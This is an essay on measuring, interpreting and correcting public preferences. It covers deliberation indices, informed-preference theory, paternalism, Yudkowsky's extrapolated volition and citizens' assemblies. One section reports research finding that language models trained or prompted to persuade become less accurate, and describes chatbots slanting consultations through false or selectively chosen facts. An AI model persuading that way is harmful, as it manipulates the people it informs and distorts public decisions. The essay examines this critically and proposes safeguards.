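| | Agreement on considerations (*c*) | Agreement on options (*p*) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Disagree on both | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Agree mainly on considerations | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| Agree only on options | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.78 |

Each participant gets a score based on their distances from everyone else, with smaller distances giving a higher score. The researchers then combine these scores into one for the group. A group can score well without consensus, as long as its members' disagreement about policy is in proportion to their disagreement about the reasons. A group whose pairs look randomly scattered scores about zero.

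The Bloomfield jury's score on the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums, all in Western countries, and scores rose in 16. The typical gain was about 0.11, so Bloomfield was an extreme case. In a Swedish study, two groups that deliberated improved, while a control group that only filled in the surveys did not. Scores rose most where organisers spent time at the start building the group, for example by having participants draw up their own principles for the discussion.

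Niemeyer and colleagues also report that formal deliberation affects the index at least as strongly as information does. This and the earlier finding that the Bloomfield jurors' attitudes moved mostly in the information phase can both be true, because one study measured how far attitudes moved and the other measured how well people's positions fit their reasons. People could change their positions a lot after learning the facts without making them fit their reasons, then improve the fit through discussion with little further change.

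For anyone interested in ends, the index is most useful for finding agreement that may be spurious. The two voters who back the visa scheme for opposite reasons would resemble the last pair in the table, so they would lower the group's score. Two of the viewpoints on the Bloomfield Track were a real case of this. Both favoured an upgrade, but "Optimists" put the community first and did not think the road harmed the environment, while "Propitiatists" put the environment first and thought it did. By the end, neither was any juror's main viewpoint.

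The coalition for the endangered species law would also score lower on the index, because its members have different reasons, even though they can all get what they want. Niemeyer and Dryzek accept this. Their ideal, in its purest form, excludes agreements without shared reasons. They consider such agreements workable but vulnerable if circumstances change. An official looking for a law that most people can live with might reasonably care less about whether its supporters share reasons.

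An organiser cannot tell from a rising score whether participants' ends stayed the same, because the considerations include both values and beliefs and the calculation treats them alike. Everyone in one group might learn that a road would bring development, while everyone in another might come to care more about rainforest. Either change could bring the members' positions into line with their reasons, and both groups' scores could rise by the same amount.

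The index also does not measure whether the beliefs are true. It deliberately excludes outside judgement of the outcome, so a group that consistently bases its positions on the same false forecast can score as well as one that has the facts right. Calculating separate correlations for statements about values and statements about facts would help, but researchers would still have to decide how to classify a statement like "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas", which could express either an end or a belief about how to protect one.

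### When the facilitator persuades

Przeworski's worry about effective but false messages applies to whoever supplies the information in a consultation. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that the index might rise if participants unconsciously adopted a framework provided by experts. They think this is unlikely in a good forum, because participants hear from advocates on different sides and bring varied perspectives of their own. A consultation in which thousands of people each talk alone with the same chatbot lacks part of that protection, because nobody else is there to object and any slant in the chatbot's account reaches every participant.

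In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how persuasive 19 language models were on 707 political issues, using three experiments with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Personalising the arguments and using a larger model mattered less. The successful methods worked largely by getting models to give a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

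These percentages are relative, so if a model moved opinion by six points before training, a 50% increase would take it to nine. The researchers were also trying to make the models persuasive, which the organiser of a consultation presumably is not. But she does want her chatbot to inform people, and the persuasive models moved people by supplying information. A participant who hears twenty claims in ten minutes can't check them, so sounding well informed may be enough to persuade them.

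The formula shows how a false claim can change a person's position. Suppose a man gives preventing injuries to children a weight of 1 and correctly believes that a lower speed limit on his road would raise the chance of preventing them by 0.3, so his support for the limit is 0.3. A chatbot then falsely tells him that the limit would cause more injuries because drivers pay less attention at low speeds. He believes it and now thinks the limit would lower the chance by 0.2. His support falls to −0.2, and the final survey records a considered opinion against the limit. He still wants to protect children as much as before, and his first answer was the better guide to that.

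As with Anna and the facts about reactors, an organiser who measured his belief before and after could still work out that he gives the objective a weight of 1. But the organiser could have learned this from a true claim, without leaving him opposed to a measure he has every reason to want.

Checking the chatbot's facts would catch the false claim, but not a misleading choice of true ones. A chatbot could accurately describe the cost of the new signs and the extra minutes on each journey but never mention injuries. The man might then give more weight to his journey than he would after hearing the whole case. To test for this, the organiser could randomly assign participants to chatbots briefed by advocates from different sides and compare the results. If the groups ended with different beliefs but similar weights, she could have more confidence in the weights. If the weights differed too,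 at least some participants must have been adjusting or working out what mattered to them during the conversation, and she should report which chatbot they had talked to.

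## When stated preferences may be corrected

If a chatbot's false claim turns a man against a speed limit that would protect children, an official who learns of the mistake has to decide what to count. She can record the answer he gave, or the answer his own wants would have led him to if he had known the facts. The argument for recording the corrected answer is easiest to follow with Anna, whose support for the reactor ban would fall from 0.4 to −0.1 if her beliefs were accurate:

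1. What Anna wants for its own sake, which is that fewer people die early, should count in the decision.
2. She supports the ban because she wants this and believes the ban would help.
3. Her belief is false, since the ban would lead to slightly more early deaths.
4. Keeping the reactors therefore respects her wishes better than banning them.

We often reason like this about people we know. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), the economist John Harsanyi imagines a man called Ron who has pneumonia and wants medicine B, although B would do nothing for him and A is the best treatment. Harsanyi says Ron's informed preference is for A. A doctor who gave him B without comment would be following his request but not helping him. She can instead explain the mistake, and Ron can then ask for A himself. An official who corrects a poll usually can't do this, because she is acting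 for thousands of people she will never talk to.

### Judging people by their own wants

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi starts from what he calls preference autonomy, the principle that only a person's own wants and preferences can be the final test of what is good for them. He separates *manifest* preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from *true* preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for choosing. He thinks society should aim to satisfy true preferences.

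This definition covers much more than factual errors. Harsanyi also excludes "spurious" preferences, which come from compulsion or self-deception, and antisocial ones such as envy and malice. Each exclusion may be justified, but the argument about Anna supports only correcting her false belief. An official who discounts voters because they are too angry to think clearly, or because she suspects they only pretend to care about rainforests, needs a different argument, which is much easier to abuse.

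The facts alone may not determine an informed preference either. Harsanyi expects most patients with a painful terminal illness to want painkillers, but he mentions that Freud refused strong ones because he preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly. Harsanyi would accept either choice if the patient had considered it carefully, so even a doctor who knew everything about the drugs would have had to ask Freud which he preferred.

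Peter Railton proposed a related test, in which a person's fully informed self acts as an adviser. According to Shemmer's summary in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), something is good for me if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk without realising that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Railton asks what the adviser wants for Lonnie, rather than for himself, because their situations differ. For example, someone who knows everything doesn't need a guidebook, but might well want an uninformed traveller to buy one.

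*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that the approach is "unworkable". In a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), Sobel says that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. Suppose a woman feels at home in her village partly because she has never seriously imagined living anywhere else. An adviser who remembered what thirty other lives were like could not feel at home there in the same way, so it is hard to see how the adviser could judge what the village is worth to her.

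Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls the ideal a "birds-eye point of view" over all the lives a person might lead, and doubts that any such single viewpoint exists. Someone has to take in the information, and what they notice and care about depends on their character. A cautious Anna and an adventurous Anna might learn the same facts and give different advice. If learning everything had changed Anna's character, the real Anna could ask why she should obey someone so unlike her. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* explains that this matters because using people's desires to judge what is good for them is appealing only if the standard is not completely alien to their own ends.

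Loeb (1995) argues that we should abandon theories that consider only what information would *cause* a person to want, because that depends partly on how the information is presented. He says we think informed desires are better than uninformed ones, but these theories don't capture what makes them better. A vivid account of one injured child might change a voter's mind when a table of accident figures would not, but that doesn't make the resulting desire any wiser.

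These objections are strong against an adviser who knows everything about every possible life, but in Anna's case we only have to work out what she would think of the ban if she learned how it would affect early deaths. The objections matter more as the correction grows. The question of whether to flood a valley and move its people to a city is about whole ways of life, and there may be no single informed answer for an official to find.

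Shemmer concludes that what my informed self could reasonably want me to want is limited by what that self could reliably convey to me. An official could adopt a similar limit and correct a position only as far as she could explain the correction to the person who holds it.

### Positions that are only partly mistaken

Clara, another invented voter, supports the ban at 0.5. She gives avoiding early deaths a weight of 1 and thinks the ban would raise the chance of avoiding them by 0.3. She also dislikes reactors as such, with a weight of 0.2. If the ban would in fact lower that chance by 0.1, her corrected support is −0.1 + 0.2, or 0.1, so she still supports it.

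If a pollster asks Clara for her main reason, she will probably mention deaths. An official who records only that reason will calculate −0.1 and conclude that Clara would oppose the ban if she knew better. To justify that conclusion, he would have to show that her dislike of reactors as such is weaker than 0.1, and none of the methods for detecting terminal wants is that precise. Most people who oppose a technology for its risks presumably also have some feelings about the technology itself, so officials could easily draw this kind of unjustified conclusion.

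Harsanyi allows for such mixtures, as when someone prefers a concert both for the music and for what it would teach him. Like Mill, he notices that a means can become an end, a change he calls *transmutation*. But he thinks this change can mislead people by making money or fitness so central to their lives that they neglect activities with more intrinsic value, contrary to their own informed preferences.

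That goes well beyond the case of Ron's medicine. A man who loves money for its own sake may have no false beliefs about it. Someone who tells him he would care less about money if he saw his life clearly is judging which of his ends should take priority, and he can reasonably dispute that judgement. An official who wants to correct factual errors should leave his attachment to money alone, however it began.

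### Who decides that a belief is false

The effects of closing a country's reactors are more disputed than the effects of an antibiotic on the wrong type of pneumonia. They depend on what replaces the reactors, how well the replacements work and how long people live near them. Harsanyi recognises that informed preferences must rest on "reasonable expectations" about the future, by which he means a carefully chosen list of possible scenarios with a probability for each. Somebody has to choose those scenarios and probabilities, and careful panels may choose differently. If one panel estimates that the ban would lower the chance of avoiding early deaths by 0.1 and another estimates that it would raise the chance by 0.05, Anna's informed preference is to oppose the ban on the first estimate and to support it on the second.

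The person who certifies the facts also chooses which errors to look for. Suppose 55% of voters support the ban and 45% oppose it. Ten points of the support depend on a false belief about cancer, and twelve points of the opposition depend on a false belief that the ban would double electricity bills. (The numbers are invented, and everyone who learns the truth changes sides.)

| Errors corrected | Support for the ban |
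|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Only the one about cancer | 45% |
| Only the one about bills | 67% |
| Both | 57% |

An official can therefore produce either result while telling only the truth. A government that has just paid for a reactor has a reason to investigate beliefs about cancer more thoroughly than beliefs about electricity bills.

Some safeguards are fairly easy to apply. The organiser can ask supporters and opponents to nominate the beliefs they want checked, and have a body with no stake in the decision check them. She can also restrict correction to claims where the evidence is settled, such as the current threshold for a tax, and treat forecasts as open to argument. This would leave many mistaken positions uncorrected. But a voter who distrusts the nuclear regulator because it has misled the public before may have good grounds for doubt, even if the regulator is right this time.

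### Overruling people in their own name

An official may still not be entitled to act on Anna's corrected position, even if her ends have authority, her position depends entirely on a belief, and that belief is certainly false. Isaiah Berlin explained one danger in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He accepted that coercing people can sometimes be justified when it serves a goal they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He objected to the claim that this is not coercion because their "real" selves want what the ruler wants. Someone who believes this can ignore what people actually say, and even oppress them, while claiming to serve them. Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what a person would choose if he were something he is not as what he actually chooses.

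Berlin's distinction separates two ways a minister might defend keeping the reactors. She might admit that most people wanted the ban and that she refused it because it would cause deaths. Voters can argue with that and remove her at the next election. If she instead announces that the public, properly understood, wanted to keep the reactors, she makes their disagreement look like more evidence that they are confused.

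A defender of correction can reply that the official is using ends Anna stated herself, not inventing a nobler Anna. That makes the impersonation less serious, but Anna still hasn't asked for the reactors to stay, and after hearing the facts she might discover another reason for the ban. Heath (1988) makes the related argument that any attempt to apply Harsanyi's theory would probably violate one of its own basic principles and would threaten personal liberty. Harsanyi himself warns that we often lack reliable information about other people's manifest preferences, and "even more so" about their true ones.

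Others object that people have a right to decide, even wrongly. The political philosopher Michael Walzer defended this right in *Philosophy and Democracy* (1981), arguing that the people's claim to rule does not depend on their knowing the truth. On this view, showing that a majority is mistaken gives an official a reason to argue with it, but not permission to replace its decision.

Harsanyi includes something similar in his own theory by giving free choice a value, *V*. If one activity would produce an outcome worth *W*₁ and another would produce a less valuable outcome worth *W*₂, a person may still choose the second as long as

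*W*₂ + *V* ≥ *W*₁

He uses this to explain why someone may read a novel when she could be looking after the poor, but we can extend the idea to public decisions. Suppose the policy people chose is worth 50, the corrected one is worth 60, and deciding for themselves is worth 15 to them. Their own choice is then worth 65, and the official should leave it alone. If their mistake reduced the value of their policy to 30, the total would be only 45, and she should overrule them. Walzer would presumably reject this calculation, because it makes people's right to decide depend on how bad their mistake is.

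Still, a public decision differs from a private one because other people bear the consequences. If closing the reactors leads to more pollution, some of those who die will be children or citizens of neighbouring countries, who had no vote. Their interests can justify limiting what a majority may do, and constitutions already impose such limits. But a minister who relies on that justification should say that the aim is to protect people from the majority, not claim to be carrying out its wishes.

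### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) makes the most far-reaching proposal for correcting what people want. He asks what goal to give an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A but his *volition* is for box B.

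He lists several ways to help. We could advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes so that he can look, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, destroy box A with a flamethrower, or let him make the mistake and learn from it. All but the last could get him the diamond, but only the first two correct his belief and leave the choice to him.

Konya and colleagues describe Yudkowsky's proposal as a kind of error correction that works out what people would want if they understood reality perfectly. In their terms, it turns a will matrix with misinformed parts into one without them. But Yudkowsky wants the machine to act on what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Only the first of these conditions is about facts. The third can remove an end as well as a mistake. For example, suppose Fred wants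 to kill Steve out of hatred but claims to be protecting others. Yudkowsky would not count this wish as part of Fred's volition, because Fred thinks hatred is never a reason to kill and would be horrified by the wish if he hated Steve less.

Yudkowsky measures such a correction by its *distance*, meaning how hard it would be to explain to the person now. Fred would agree about the boxes at once. Other corrections would take years of education to explain, and some would leave him completely baffled. The further the machine extrapolates, the more certainty it should require before making something happen, though it can give more weight to a warning. For example, if it extrapolates us so far that we can no longer understand our future selves, it might find that they would probably treasure cheesecake. Yudkowsky says that this may not be a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but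 is probably a good reason to stop people destroying it. In a remark quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he explains that the machine should keep options open where people's extrapolated wishes conflict.

Yudkowsky does not extend this licence to human officials. He says people helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering for someone else's good. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky also has personal reasons for this view. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he recalls that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and tried to act on his behalf.

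Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky called it obsolete because he had confused a method for finding out which future humanity wants with a description of that future. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, treats his proposal as a goal only for builders who are extremely confident they can control a very advanced AI, and as far too difficult for a first attempt.

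It also describes a problem that any method of correction faces. Suppose the ancient Greeks had built such a machine and looked at its plans before switching it on. They might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and overridden a good result. If they had refused to look, they could have missed a disastrous error. Similarly, an official learns nothing from corrected polls if she rejects every one that surprises her, but she will never notice when the method fails if she accepts them all. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that ordinary humans probably shouldn't try to implement extrapolated volition, even with a long time to deliberate.

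### The assembly and the electorate

An official could inform some people and ask what they want, rather than guess what informed people would want. Konya and colleagues present the Irish abortion case as evidence that this works, because 64% of the citizens' assembly backed terminations without restriction up to twelve weeks and 66.4% of voters later backed repeal.

However, the two groups answered different questions. Assembly members voted on what the law should allow, while voters decided whether to replace the constitutional ban with a clause that let parliament regulate abortion. Someone who wanted abortion to be legal only after rape had a good reason to vote for repeal, but would have voted against the assembly's recommendation. The assembly also voted on a question closer to the referendum's, and 87% of members said the constitution should not keep the existing provision in full,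 about 20 points above the referendum result.

The comparison has some value because the government had published its plan for a twelve-week limit before the referendum, and many voters must have had it in mind. But even if the questions had been identical, a match within three points would have been partly luck, because a random sample of 100 people in which 64% agree has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

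The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that a government should not adopt an assembly's recommendations without a referendum, even if the assembly reliably predicts what everyone would think after the same five weekends. Members begin as a fair sample of the public, but what they learn makes them different from everyone else. If their conclusions become law, the rest of the population has to obey rules that nobody has persuaded them to accept.

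Lafont also denies that an individual citizen has good reason to defer to the majority of such a sample. Suppose an Irish woman who opposed abortion heard that 64% of the members had backed the twelve-week rule. The other 36% had attended the same weekends, and she could not know which group she would have joined. A supporter of assemblies can answer that the majority view is still the best available estimate of what most informed people would think. That seems right, but knowing the estimate would not tell her what the arguments were.

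Lafont still sees a use for assemblies. They can show that public opinion would change if people considered an issue carefully, and so start a wider debate. Ireland used its assembly more or less in this way. The assembly advised, a parliamentary committee examined its recommendations, and the whole electorate voted on the constitution.

### Five readings of one poll

Imagine a pollster asks 1,000 people whether the country should ban nuclear reactors, and 580 say yes. An official could report public opinion in any of these ways (all the figures are invented).

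| Reading | Report |
|---|---|
| Take the answer at face value | 58% support the ban. |
| Inform people and ask again | 47% support it. |
| Simulate informed opinion | 44% would support it. |
| Ask for objectives instead | 97% want fewer early deaths from electricity production, and experts expect the ban to cause more. |
| Report positions and beliefs side by side | 58% support the ban, and 40% of all respondents support it and also expect it to prevent early deaths. |

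All five reports could be accurate, yet the first suggests that the government should introduce the ban and the next three suggest that it should not.

If we take the answer at face value, we assume that what people say about the ban is what should count. Their answer is the best guide to how they would vote tomorrow, and this reading attributes nothing to them that they didn't say. But a minister who reads the answer as a statement of ends will think 58% of the public object to reactors in themselves, and may give Anna a policy that defeats her purpose.

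If the pollster informs people and asks again, their own answer is final, so anyone who has heard the argument and still disagrees can say so. This approach assumes that the information is accurate, that people accept it and that it changes only the beliefs it is meant to change. Respondents may also guess which answer the pollster hopes for. Lafont's objection applies too, because millions of other citizens have not heard what these 1,000 heard. Publishing the same information and allowing time for argument before the decision would partly address that objection.

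A simulation of informed opinion assumes that well informed and poorly informed people with similar backgrounds want the same things. Nobody has expressed the resulting opinion, so nobody can explain, defend or withdraw it. The simulation could justify spending money to inform the public before a vote, but it cannot entitle a government to skip the vote, because the people whose opinions it predicts would have no chance to show that the prediction was wrong.

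Asking for objectives leaves the forecasting to experts and assumes that the list contains everything people care about. Ben wants fewer early deaths, so he would be one of the 97%, and his objection to reactors as such would disappear from the results. The figure would be the same whether 20 or 400 people shared that objection, unless the pollster offered "no reactors" as a separate objective.

The most cautious approach is to report positions and beliefs side by side. If the belief about early deaths is false and no opponents change sides, support after people learn the truth would be between 18% (if all 400 supporters who hold the belief changed their minds) and 58% (if none did). This wide range shows how much support could depend on the error, without predicting who would change their mind. The approach assumes that people report their beliefs honestly. Its main risk is that readers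 will treat the supporters as ignorant, so the pollster should check the opponents' beliefs just as carefully and publish both.

The minister still has to decide what to do after this last report, and she may want to inform people and ask again first. If she then keeps the reactors, she can tell Anna that the ban would have caused deaths, but she should tell Ben that she has decided against him.
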